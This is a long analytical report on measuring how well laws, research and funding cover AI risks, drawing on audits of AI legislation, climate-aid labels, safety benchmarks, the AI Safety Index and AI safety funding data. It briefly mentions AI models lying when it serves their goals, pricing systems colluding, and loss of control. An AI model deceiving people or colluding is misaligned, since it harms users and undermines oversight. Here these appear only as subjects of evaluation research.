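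The model could also miss documents, and the pilot was too small to show how often it misses those that mention rare risks. If about 1.3% of documents mention multi-agent risks, a set of six will usually contain none. The MIT AI Risk Initiative says a systematic validation study is still under way. Human coders would not settle every case either. *Unmitigated?* (2026) applied the same 24 risks to company reports and found that, on whether a passage acknowledged any risk at all, human coders agreed with the model more than with each other.

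Anyone working on bioweapons should know that the appendix to the paper by Hung and colleagues prints the definition of weapons and mass harm under the heading for fraud and scams, and vice versa. If this is only a printing error, the counts are unaffected. If the model used the switched definitions, the correct figures for weapons could be the ones reported for fraud, which are 160 documents that mention the risk and 62 that cover it well. Reading a few of the documents would show which is the case.

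Most of the archive consists of US federal documents, so a low count is weak evidence about coverage in Europe or China. Many of the documents have no legal force. The MIT AI Risk Initiative classes most of the archive as "hard law", meaning text with binding obligations, but that label includes bills. Only 43% of the hard-law documents are enacted, while 46% are defunct and the rest are proposals.

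Of the 684 federal documents, 112 mention cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, and 48 have good coverage. If 43% of those 48 are enacted, the same share as for all hard law in the archive, about 21 remain. Some of the 21 may be sections of the same act, and some may only require an agency to write a plan. The online map sorts documents by legislative status, so a reviewer can filter for the enacted ones directly and then read the 20 or so that are left.

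An omission can mislead in the other direction. Hung and colleagues compared the documents with the opinions of 272 experts, who had rated how vulnerable each economic sector is to each risk on a scale from 1 to 5. For each pair of a risk and a sector, they calculated:

divergence = (vulnerability rating − 1) ÷ 4 − share of the documents on that risk that mention the sector

Experts rated finance as extremely vulnerable to fraud (a rating of 5), but only 20% of the documents on fraud mention finance, so the divergence is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. This high score doesn't show that the law neglects fraud in finance. Fraud was illegal long before AI, and finance is heavily regulated by general rules that are mostly outside the archive. The divergence would also reach zero only if every document on fraud mentioned finance, which nobody would expect. Hung and colleagues therefore use their scores to find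 places that need a closer look, and here the reviewer should read banking law next.

General law may also matter for multi-agent risks, which include collusion between AI systems. Competition law already prohibits companies from agreeing to fix prices. A search of AGORA would probably not show whether that law also covers pricing systems that learn to keep prices high without any agreement, which is a question for a competition lawyer.

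Even an AI law in force may not address the systems that worry AI safety researchers. The MIT team found that the documents mostly refer to "AI systems" and "AI models" in general and put little emphasis on the most advanced ("frontier") systems. A general duty to test AI may cover these systems without naming them, but tests that would never reveal a dangerous capability could satisfy it.

### Franklin's 21 instruments

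Franklin took a much smaller sample and read it more closely. It consists of 21 prominent instruments, including the EU AI Act, the risk framework of the US standards agency NIST, the Bletchley Declaration that governments signed in 2023, and the safety policies of leading AI companies. Franklin scored each one from 0 to 3 on 29 risk subcategories, which makes 609 scores with a mean of 0.64. The subcategories belong to eight risk areas:

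| Risk area | Average score |
|---|---|
| Alignment and control | 1.04 |
| Governance and institutional | 0.85 |
| Security and conflict | 0.73 |
| Long-term and existential | 0.67 |
| Information and epistemic | 0.62 |
| Operational and infrastructure | 0.48 |
| Human and societal | 0.35 |
| Economic and systemic | 0.30 |

Even the highest average is barely above the score for a mention. Franklin also reports that 58% of the scores are 0, 30% are 1, 10% are 2 and 2% are 3. These percentages describe the 168 scores for whole risk areas (21 × 8) and imply a mean of 0.56 (0.30 + 2 × 0.10 + 3 × 0.02). The mean of 0.64 is different because it describes the 609 scores for subcategories.

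The difference probably comes from rounding. Scores for whole areas are averages, such as 0.3, and have to be converted to whole numbers to fit the split. If Franklin rounded them, an instrument that mentions one of three risks in an area would score 0.33 and be counted in the 58% "not addressed". The share of areas that an instrument doesn't mention at all would then be below 58%. The 2% at the top is only three or four scores, nearly all for the EU AI Act and the EU's Digital Services Act.

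An average over instruments is also a poor test of a coverage claim. If all 21 instruments mention a risk only in their preambles, its average score is 1.0. If one law regulates another risk with penalties and the other 20 instruments don't mention it, its average is 3 ÷ 21, or 0.14, even though this risk is much better covered wherever the law applies. A reviewer would learn more from the highest score for each risk and a note of whom the instrument with that score binds.

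In Franklin's results, company policies score higher than the EU AI Act on the risks closest to AI safety. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's framework each score 2.3 on both "alignment and control" and "security and conflict". OpenAI's policy scores 2.0 on security and conflict. The Act scores 1.3 on alignment and control and 0.5 on security and conflict.

If the company scores are plain averages, the exact figures can't be right. Franklin also reports that no company policy scores 3 on any subcategory, and scores of 2 or lower can't average 2.3. The companies would still score higher than the Act if their scores were capped at 2.0, so the contrast probably still holds.

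Based on the scores, company policies go into more detail about alignment and security than the EU's documents do, which may make them useful models for a regulator. This doesn't mean that the companies have these risks better covered. A company can rewrite its own policy, and nobody can fine it for breaking a promise that the law does not require it to keep. The European Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models, though it has few staff to do so.

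The same policies contain little about other risks. Anthropic's scores 0.3 on economic and systemic risks and DeepMind's scores 0.0, while both score 0.3 on human and societal risks. Franklin argues that companies write about risks when solving them also helps their business, since safe products let them keep growing, and avoid risks they contribute to, such as market concentration. This is plausible, but a policy on testing models before release may omit unemployment simply because testing does not reduce it.

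One person assigned all the scores and chose the instruments and categories. Franklin published the reasoning and excerpts behind each score, so others can challenge them, but there is no measure of how far a second scorer would agree. For AGORA's own labels, by comparison, two separate pairs of people coded the same 21 documents. Their agreement was 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and as low as 0.43 for some labels. Trained people using a codebook can disagree that much, so small differences in Franklin's table mean very little.

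### Where the two studies agree

Economic risks are near the bottom in both studies. They have the lowest average in Franklin's matrix, and only 36 of the federal documents mention inequality and worse jobs, while 16 mention the devaluation of human effort. The agreement is somewhat more convincing because the studies used different samples and scoring methods. It gives little support to the claim that regulators are dealing with AI's effects on work, although neither study covers general labour law or social insurance.

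Weaker evidence suggests that power concentration also gets little coverage. Only one of the 684 federal documents covers it well. Franklin writes that company policies ignore market concentration, but puts the concentration of AI companies under governance and institutional risks, which have the second-highest average score. That average includes other risks, so the score for concentration alone could still be very low.

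Both studies suggest that the pattern arises because documents cover risks that fit existing tools, such as security standards, privacy rules and model testing, and give less coverage to risks that need several ministries to act together or that no one is clearly responsible for. Neither study tested this explanation, but it gives a reviewer a reason to be especially suspicious of claims that a risk is covered when no existing agency is responsible for it.

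The studies can't be compared on other risks. Alignment and control is Franklin's best-covered area, while only 6% of the federal documents mention AI pursuing its own goals. Both findings can be true because Franklin chose instruments for their relevance to frontier AI, including company policies written about this problem, whereas the federal documents include everything from defence procurement to weather forecasting. Franklin's area may also be broader than the MIT subdomain. Franklin's 1.04 is an average score on a four-point scale, so it can't be converted into a share of documents.

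### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

Both studies describe texts that already exist. International talks are harder to score, because they can produce meetings and reports for years before anyone writes a rule. For example, states have discussed autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, at the United Nations under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This treaty has 128 member states and makes decisions by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

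The talks moved slowly. At the treaty's review conference in 2021, after eight years of discussion, states agreed to one more year of talks with ten days of meetings, as the campaign group Stop Killer Robots reported in *Historic opportunity to regulate killer robots fails*. In 2023 they gave a group of government experts a mandate to draw up elements of a possible instrument. The group was to hold ten days of formal meetings a year, or 30 days over three years, adopt its report by consensus and submit it to the next review conference in November 2026 (United Nations, 2025).

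The experts adopted their report on 4 September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) describes how Russia, the United States and other states weakened the report. The final version no longer refers to the design and development of weapons, or to whether they are predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable.

The review conference ended on 21 November. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that states agreed to spend two years developing an instrument on autonomous weapons but left open whether it will be legally binding. More than 100 states had wanted a treaty, according to LB.ua's Ukrainian news report *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), which also quotes Stop Killer Robots as saying that the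 discussions had already lasted 13 years.

Armies have begun using autonomous weapons while talks about them continue. *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), by the International Committee of the Red Cross, describes the weapons as already in use and spreading fast. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* is more cautious, citing activists who say that armies have deployed armed drones able to strike targets independently in some cases, but not yet widely.

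The talks on lethal autonomous weapons have reached the rung of provisions at best, though a reviewer who counted meetings, reports and participating states would conclude that arms-control bodies had this risk well covered. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the experts have agreed over the years that states should limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations, and train the people who operate the weapons. These recommendations would probably score a 2 on Franklin's scale, which counts recommended practices as provisions. But they carry no penalty for states that ignore them, so the risk could have a respectable score while the weapons spread.

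Defenders of the talks reply that binding rules are a poor measure of what slow diplomacy achieves. Talks can teach officials about a new technology, create shared definitions and make some uses of a weapon unacceptable before any treaty exists. The experts' mandate required them to bring in legal, military and technical expertise. Human Rights Watch considers the text from the talks, even in its weakened form, a sufficient basis for negotiations. Julien Thoeni, the Swiss diplomat who chaired the November conference, called the new mandate a "concrete result", according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

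Some evidence suggests that the talks changed some states' positions. During one week of meetings in 2026, the number of states in favour of negotiating from the experts' draft rose from over 40 to over 70, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation. In October, 163 states backed a UN General Assembly resolution calling for negotiations. Such broad support would be useful if the states in favour decided to write a treaty without the others.

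The resistance comes from states that make these weapons. The News International lists the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of binding rules. A norm shared by 163 states may do little to reduce harm if the main producers reject it, though it could still influence which weapons their customers buy. It is also hard to know whether, without the talks, the weapons would have spread faster or frustrated governments would have started negotiating elsewhere years ago.

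A reviewer can test the reply by looking for effects outside the talks. If the talks have built norms, some defence ministries should have changed their procurement rules, testing or orders to commanders, and their officials should be able to trace those changes to the discussions. If the talks have built expertise, some officials who learned the subject in Geneva should now be writing national policy. If interviews with a dozen ministries revealed several such cases, the talks would deserve credit for reducing the risk even without a treaty. A funder would have little reason to leave autonomous weapons to the UN until 2028 if the interviews revealed none.

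## Reading the work to see whether it reduces the risk

Counts of grants, papers, staff and laws mostly measure attention. Someone has to read the work to find out how much of it is effective. Researchers have done this for thousands of foreign aid projects labelled as climate work, and found that between a third and two-thirds had no clear link to climate.

### How attention can grow without effective work

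People choose labels that bring them money or approval. In *Safetywashing*, a study of tests for AI safety, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) describe researchers who present work on making AI more capable as safety research because grantmakers want to fund safety. They think companies do the same under pressure from regulators or the public, and that people tend to accept anything a famous safety researcher releases as safety research. They did not measure how common any of this is. Where it happens, a new funding programme can make a field seem to be doing more work on a risk when its researchers have mostly changed how they describe their work.

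The same word can also refer to different problems. Belgium once reported a project on the "monetary climate" of the Democratic Republic of Congo as climate aid. Most mix-ups are harder to spot. "Alignment" can mean making a chatbot's answers more pleasing to users or stopping a powerful system from pursuing its own goals, and a keyword search will count work on both.

Researchers also need results, so they tend to choose questions they can answer with the data and tools they have. An economist can measure how AI affected wages last year, but not how it will affect them once it can perform most jobs. AI safety has the same problem with benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI systems. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviewed about 210 safety benchmarks and found that 68% test only single exchanges of one prompt and one reply, although many of the systems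 that matter for safety act over many steps. Single exchanges are probably popular because they are much cheaper to test.

Even good work may go unused, or go out of date before anyone uses it. According to *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), many public benchmarks stop being valid because the answers leak into training data or because the best models all reach top scores. Wide use doesn't prove that work is valuable. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) points out that benchmark scores influence safety checks before release and guidelines for buying AI, yet people rarely check what the scores measure. A company that relies on a poor test may release a dangerous system with more confidence than if it had run no test.

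### What readers found under climate labels

Since 1998, donor countries have used "Rio markers" to tell the OECD which of their aid projects address climate change. A project scores 2 if climate is its principal objective, 1 if climate is a significant objective and 0 otherwise. Donors score their own projects, and the OECD checks the scores only occasionally.

Michaelowa and Michaelowa (2010), in *Coding Error or Statistical Embellishment?*, compared these markers with the project descriptions, first by keyword search and then by reading them. (*World Development* published a version in 2011.) Between 1995 and 2008, 21 donors had marked 10,414 of their 636,962 projects as climate-related. Of the marked projects, 4,321 (41%) were clearly related to climate and 3,226 (31%) clearly were not, including a Belgian film festival and an American project on the calls of savannah elephants. The other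 2,867 had descriptions too short to classify them. At the time, the marker was supposed to cover only work to limit greenhouse gases, and 27% of the marked projects met that definition.

The study also found 12,238 climate-related projects that donors had not marked. The marker had a precision of 41% (the share of marked projects that were climate-related) and a recall of only 26% (the share of climate-related projects that were marked). The recall figure is unfairly low because most of the missed projects were about adapting to climate change, which the marker did not yet cover. For work to limit greenhouse gases alone, recall was 46%.

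Donors later introduced a separate marker for adaptation. For *Assessing the credibility of how climate adaptation aid projects are categorised*, Weikmans, Roberts and colleagues (2017) read the titles and descriptions of all 5,200 projects that donors had given this marker for 2012. They found that 66% had no explicit adaptation aim. Donors had claimed $10.1 billion of adaptation aid, but only $2.35 billion of it seemed genuine. The paper also describes an earlier audit by Junghans and Harmeling, which covered 2010.

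| Projects audited | Method | Label clearly wrong or unsupported | Including projects too vague to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,414 marked as climate-related, 1995–2008 | Keywords, then reading | 31% | 59% |
| 6,107 marked as adaptation, 2010 | Keywords, then reading | 65% | Not separated |
| 5,200 marked as adaptation, 2012 | Reading every description | 66% | 75% |

The OECD's staff objected to the first of these audits because keywords, they said, miss relevant projects described in other words, donors may know more than the short public descriptions include, and a project worth thousands of dollars should not count the same as one worth $100 million. Weikmans and colleagues answered the first and third objections by reading every description and adding up the money. The share that failed was almost the same as in the keyword-based audit for 2010, so keywords were probably not the main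 reason for the high failure rate.

The objection about missing information is harder to answer. Some officials had more detailed documents than the researchers, although others worked from the same descriptions. Still, a review that Sweden carried out or commissioned of its own aid found that only half of the adaptation labels were correct. Weikmans and colleagues also had the resources for only one round of coding, so they could not measure how often two readers would have agreed.

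Misunderstanding explains many of the errors. Weikmans and colleagues sorted the projects by subject and found that 56% were environmental work with no adaptation component, 14% were about cutting emissions and 28% had nothing to do with climate or the environment. These are presumably shares of the mislabelled projects only, since they leave almost no room for genuine adaptation projects. Michaelowa and Michaelowa found that political factors also systematically influenced the coding, and Weikmans and colleagues give the strength of green parties and media coverage of climate talks as examples.

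Many donors adjust for doubtful projects with a coefficient, which works like the relevance discount for academics. For projects where adaptation is a secondary aim, they count between 0 and 100% of the money, depending on the donor. But even a coefficient of zero would have left almost $2.7 billion in projects that donors said were mainly about adaptation, more than the $2.35 billion that remained after reading both kinds of project. No discount on secondary aims could have corrected the total, because donors had also wrongly labeled many projects as mainly about adaptation.

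### Safety benchmarks that track capability

Ren and colleagues used statistics, rather than reading, to check whether the "safety" label was accurate. They wanted to know whether scores on safety benchmarks rise simply because models become more capable. If they do, a company can train a larger model and present the better score as progress on safety, a practice Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

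They took 26 chat models available by 2024 and their results on twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning. They put every test on the same scale, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then used principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most. The weighted total for each model is its capabilities score:

capabilities score of model i = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

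B is the table of results, with one row per model and one column per test, and PC₁ is the list of weights. The capabilities score alone captured about 71% of the variation in the results. The team then ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is 100% if they are identical and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. Ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other, and the team treated anything below 40% as low.

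| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long texts, a task used in research on supervising advanced AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving good answers in conversation | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups equally | 33.2% |
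| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that people wrote to get around safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge that could help with bioweapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability, but benchmarks on the same topic could differ widely. More capable models did better on ETHICS, which tests whether a model knows what is right. MACHIAVELLI, which tests how ethically a model behaves in text-based games, had a correlation of −49.9% with capability.

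If the correlation is high, a paper that raises the score may only achieve what developers would have achieved by building better models. But if developers will improve the property anyway, the problem may need little dedicated work, and Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to concentrate on problems that will persist. The expected improvement is reassuring only if the benchmark measures the danger. Better scores on TruthfulQA, for example, don't show that a model will be honest when lying would serve its goals.

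When adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024) posted *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a summary of the study, on LessWrong, readers criticised the method. One of them, shash42, argued that the correlations reflect the history of AI models more than the benchmarks. More capable models tend to be newer, and their developers may also have done more safety work on them. If developers started removing knowledge of weapons from their best models, the WMDP correlation could become positive even if the test stayed the same. One of the study's researchers, adamk, agreed that the correlations depend on the choice of models and don't show causes, but considered them a practical starting point.

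Another reader, nostalgebraist, noted that a correlation does not measure how much the scores differ. The correlation could be perfect even if the most capable model beat the least capable by only half a point, a gain no company would advertise. adamk accepted that the paper could have explained this better.

The small number of models also makes it hard to tell low correlations from high ones. Even if all 26 were independent, a measured correlation of 40% would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 68%. The true interval is wider because models from the same company resemble each other.

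In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested four safety benchmarks for AI agents and found that results from small sets of models can be misleading. One benchmark, R-Judge, asks a model to decide whether records of an agent's actions are safe. The share of harmless records that a model recognised as harmless had a correlation of 0.85 with its general knowledge among the first nine models, but 0.16 among 20. An apparent trade-off between two benchmarks (a correlation of −0.64 among seven models) also disappeared among 18 models (+0.02).

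Wang and colleagues also examined what earns a good score. A program that called every record unsafe would score 0.69 on R-Judge's main measure, higher than five of the 21 models tested. AgentHarm scores how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so a model that tries and fails gets the same credit as one that refuses. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, was the safest of 18 on AgentHarm but the worst at recognising harmless records on R-Judge. Before counting a method as effective because it improved a safety score, a reviewer therefore needs to know which score it was and whether a more capable or less competent model would have produced the same improvement. Papers often don't provide enough information to judge. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) describes a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 papers on AI benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

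### A protocol for reading a sample

A reviewer can check a field's work on a risk by reading a random sample of papers from a broad search. If the reviewer reads the most cited papers or asks a specialist for good examples, the results will describe the field's best work instead of its typical work.

At least one rater should come from the adjacent field and one from AI safety. They read each paper in full and answer four questions separately, before discussing it:

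| Question | The answer is yes if |
|---|---|
| Does it address the same risk? | The harm it studies is the one in the coverage claim, or a step that leads to it |
| Does it assume AI that is as capable? | Its conclusions would hold for AI as capable as the claim supposes |
| Does it propose something usable? | It describes a measure and identifies someone with the power to take it |
| Has anyone used it? | A law, standard or company practice changed, and a record connects the change to the work |

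These questions are stricter than the rubric for conference papers, which measures how central safety is to a paper. A study of DNA screening that never mentions AI can pass the question about capable AI if the screening would still work against an attacker with an expert AI assistant. For technical papers, raters should also ask whether a more capable model alone would have produced the result.

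Two of the questions can be unfair to good research. A paper that measures which jobs AI can do may propose nothing, yet a ministry may need its data before it can design any policy. Raters should note such papers separately and name the proposal that depends on them. Research takes time to be used, so a paper from last month will almost always fail the last question. It is better to report use separately, and only for papers that are at least two years old. If a law used the paper, raters can use the enforcement ladder to decide how much weight to give that use.

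The reviewer then reports how many papers passed and how often the raters agreed. Plain agreement can look high when most papers fail, since two careless raters who reject almost everything will agree almost every time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

It is 1 when the raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would predict.

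### A worked sample of 50 papers

Suppose a search finds 400 papers by economists on AI and work, and a reviewer wants to know how many address the risk from the earlier example, that AI takes over most paid work. An economist and an AI safety researcher read 50 of the papers, chosen at random. A paper passes if the answer to each of the first three questions is yes. The numbers here are invented.

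| | AI safety researcher passes it | AI safety researcher fails it |
|---|---|---|
| **Economist passes it** | 5 | 5 |
| **Economist fails it** | 1 | 39 |

The raters agree on 44 papers, or 88%. The economist passes 20% of the papers and the AI safety researcher 12%, so they would agree by chance on 0.2 × 0.12 + 0.8 × 0.88 = 72.8%. Kappa is (0.88 − 0.728) ÷ (1 − 0.728), or about 0.56, which is much less impressive than 88%.

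After discussing the six disputed papers, they pass two of them, which makes seven out of 50, or 14%. For a small sample, the Wilson interval gives a better range than the simple standard error:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.14, n = 50 and z = 1.96, the 95% interval runs from 7% to 26%. For the whole set of 400 papers, that means between 28 and 105, with a best estimate of 56.

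This interval covers only the chance variation in which papers were sampled. Counting only the five papers that both raters passed gives an interval of 4% to 21%. Counting all 11 that at least one rater passed gives 13% to 35%. The reviewer should report these ranges too, because a different pair of raters might have settled the disputes differently.

Knowing where papers failed is also useful. Suppose 17 of the 50 papers addressed the same risk, 11 of those assumed AI that was capable enough, and seven of those proposed something usable. A funder could then pay the economists behind the six papers that assumed weaker AI to rerun their models assuming more capable AI. This would probably cost less than starting six new projects.

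If all seven papers contain detailed proposals, they meet the first condition of the example claim, which required five. The second condition was that a government had begun to implement one of the proposals. Even if the raters find no sign that anyone has used any of the 50 papers, governments could still have used up to about 23 of the 400. To check, the reviewer should list the governments that have adopted relevant policies and ask their officials what research they relied on.

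### Expert grading in the AI Safety Index

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a prominent example of experts grading safety work. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, published this fourth edition in July. The index grades the practices of nine AI companies, so it can't show whether another field covers a risk, but parts of its method are worth copying.

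The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. They used public documents and a survey, which five of the nine companies answered. Seven experts then used this evidence to grade each company from A+ to F in the areas they knew best. They graded against absolute standards instead of ranking the companies. The panel included Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance institute at Oxford. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area, then averaged the area grades for an overall score.

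Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+. But it and OpenAI each got a D+ in existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that could match or exceed people. Google DeepMind got a D, and the other six companies each got an F. Someone checking whether companies are covering loss of control should use the existential safety grades, not the overall ones.

Some indicators measure attention. Those under information sharing include whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement against developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Under safety frameworks, companies without a framework still got some credit for signing general commitments, which one reviewer dismissed as generic. Experts could weight the indicators within an area as they liked, so readers can't tell how much these actions raised a company's grade.

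The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies report about themselves, and that secrecy can be hard to distinguish from poor practice. It also keeps the individual grades confidential. An average of C could mean four experts gave a C, or two gave an A and two an F. Without the individual grades, outsiders cannot calculate kappa or see which areas the experts disagreed about.

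The written comments suggest that some disagreements would be deep. One reviewer rejected interpretability as a main safety strategy because "detection is not prevention". Interpretability is the largest subdomain of safety papers at the leading machine learning conferences, so a panel of such reviewers might fail hundreds of papers that other safety researchers consider central. Anyone who recruits only one rater from AI safety may therefore be measuring that rater's views on strategy.

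### When raters undervalue another field's work

AI safety researchers may reject good work because it uses unfamiliar terms or doesn't discuss the scenarios they worry about. An economist's paper on taxing capital might never mention AI taking over most jobs but still contain the best available plan for sharing income if that happened. The OECD's staff had a similar worry about outsiders who judged aid projects from keywords and short descriptions. In the worked sample, the economist passed ten papers and the AI safety researcher passed six, so the researcher could have been too strict or the economist too generous.

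Companies have made this kind of complaint about the AI Safety Index. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that Mistral, which came last, told AFP that the index's framework doesn't suit its approach to developing models. Some indicators may fit Mistral poorly because it releases models that anyone can download and modify, but that doesn't explain why the company hasn't published a safety framework.

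The Future of Life Institute tried to prevent unfair comparisons with Chinese companies by giving the panel an explanation of Chinese AI rules, so that reviewers would not assume that companies everywhere publish voluntary policies, as American and European ones often do. The Index still describes relying entirely on government guidance as "complete passivity" in the face of existential risk. This could be a fair judgement or the bias that the explanation was meant to prevent. One of the seven experts works in Beijing, and comparing that expert's grades with the others' would help to show which.

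A mixed panel makes such comparisons possible. Raters from the adjacent field can explain what a term means or why a modest-looking result matters, and raters from AI safety can point out when a proposal would fail against more capable AI. The panel should also include someone who would have to use the work, such as a finance ministry official. Weikmans and colleagues have proposed a similar arrangement for climate aid, in which the donor labels a project, the recipient country confirms the label, and an international committee checks it. In research, the author corresponds to the donor. Before recording a failure, the reviewer can ask the author to point to a passage that answers the question, which also helps with missing information.

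Blind rating guards against prejudice about who did the work. The reviewer removes the names of authors, journals and funders, and the raters score alone so that a senior colleague cannot sway them. Vocabulary can still reveal a paper's field, so someone can rewrite each paper as a two-page summary in plain language, with the same headings every time, and ask the authors to correct mistakes. To test the blinding, the reviewer can ask raters to guess which field each summary came from. The blinding has failed if they are right much more often than chance.

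The reviewer can also measure the bias by mixing in AI safety papers and showing half of the raters the originals and the other half the blind summaries. Suppose AI safety raters pass 12% of the economics papers when they see the originals and 20% when they see the summaries, but pass 40% of the AI safety papers either way. If there are enough papers to rule out chance, the eight-point rise suggests that unfamiliar language or names lowered the pass rate for the economics originals. The remaining gap between 20% and 40% could reflect a real difference in how much the papers help with the risk, or a belief the raters share about what helps, which blinding can't remove.

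## How funders have mapped the field

Funders usually want to know who is already working on a problem before they fund more work on it, so several have mapped the money and organisations around AI. Most of these maps cover only one community, usually the mapmaker's own. A map that showed AI safety and its adjacent fields side by side could save a reviewer weeks of searching.

### What AI safety funders count

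McAleese, who later estimated how many people work in the field, also estimated its funding in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, last updated in January 2025. He combined grant data from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the Survival and Flourishing Fund and several smaller funders. He counted only work to reduce risks from advanced AI, such as human extinction, and excluded spending on the labour market, fairness, privacy, ethics and disinformation. He expected issues like unemployment and bias to be less neglected because they are more visible and closer in time. This is a claim about coverage that his data can't test, because they exclude the relevant grants.

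The overview is still useful as history. McAleese collected earlier estimates that put spending at about $9 million in 2017 and $40 million in 2019. In 2023, Open Philanthropy alone spent about $46 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund spent about $30 million.

McAleese also estimated spending that the funders' databases don't show. He multiplied the size of the safety teams at four AI companies by typical salaries, then roughly doubled the result to cover offices, computing and other costs, which gave about $32 million a year. For universities, he estimated about $1 million a year, plus $10 million in 2023 from a National Science Foundation (NSF) programme on safe learning systems. He based his university figure on a rough model and on his impression that Open Philanthropy and similar funders paid for most of the university groups he had listed. The Federation of American Scientists'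 sample implies that NSF spent perhaps $80 million to $120 million a year on grants aimed mainly at trustworthy AI. This figure and McAleese's can both be right if about nine-tenths of that research does nothing to help control advanced AI.

The total depends on the source even for the largest funder on his map. A table in the comments on the overview puts Open Philanthropy's AI safety funding in 2024 at $63.6 million. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives $168 million for the same year, across technical safety, security and fieldbuilding. The wider scope probably explains part of the difference, since fieldbuilding includes training programmes and events. Late publication of grants may explain some of the rest.

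Manifund, a crowdfunding site that hosts many AI safety projects, keeps a newer list, mainly for people who want grants. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), updated on 1 November, gives these totals:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Where the 2026 figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | The funder's own forecast |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | Manifund's estimate; the foundation has published no list of these grants |
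| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | A target in hiring materials that Longview has since taken down |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | An upper limit for all its causes, including animal welfare |
| Astralis Foundation | Not given | $100 million | A target in a job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Published recommendations |
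| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 million | A forecast for its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15 million | $40 million | Private communications |
| Five smaller funders | $17 million | $53 million | Mostly estimates |

The 2026 column adds up to about $1.85 billion, more than three times the 2025 column, though some money appears in two rows because funders give to each other. By the start of November, only about $370 million of the 2026 total, or a fifth, had appeared in published grants or running totals. The rest is targets, forecasts and commitments that outsiders can't sort by risk.

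Coefficient's public database omits some of its largest grants. Manifund couldn't find the $160 million grant to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, which Coefficient had announced in July. The database also omitted more than $70 million for Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, and $10 million for an institute to encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. The three grants total about $240 million, as much as the database showed for Coefficient's main AI fund in all of 2026. Coefficient says it committed $352 million to AI safety in August alone, more than the database showed for its two relevant funds combined for the year.

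Someone who used the database to decide which kinds of safety research lack money would therefore have missed at least half of the funding. Older entries also change. The 2025 total for one of the two funds fell from $97 million to $85 million within two weeks, and Manifund infers that Coefficient changes the dates or categories of some grants after publishing them.

Manifund's *Trace*, a database of more than 4,900 grants worth $3.5 billion, draws on public sources, so when a funder publishes little, it may contain only a lump estimate of that funder's giving. For example, it estimates the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund's total giving at $47 million but itemises only 9% of that.

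The Bulletin mentions funders other than AI safety's usual donors only in passing. It describes AI Forge, a programme through which DARPA (the Pentagon's research agency) and NSF fund university work on interpretability and control, but leaves it out of the totals. It doesn't mention MacArthur or Ford, two of the foundations behind Humanity AI. These omissions make sense in a guide for people seeking AI safety grants, but a reviewer can't infer anything about those foundations' work from the Bulletin.

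### Splitting grants between causes

The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes its recommendations, so anyone can sort them by cause. One breakdown of its 2025 round covered 89 organisations and $34.2 million. The analyst looked briefly at each organisation's website and recent work, then assigned it to one or two causes.

The low estimate for a cause counts only organisations that work mainly or entirely on it. The high estimate adds the full grant of every organisation that has it as one of two causes. The best guess is the average of the two, so it counts half of each two-cause grant.

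| Cause | Low estimate | High estimate | Best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | $28.2 million | $30.6 million | $29.4 million |
| Biosecurity | $2.3 million | $2.9 million | $2.6 million |
| Other global catastrophic risks | $30,000 | $292,000 | $161,000 |
| Various | $1.3 million | $2.9 million | $2.1 million |

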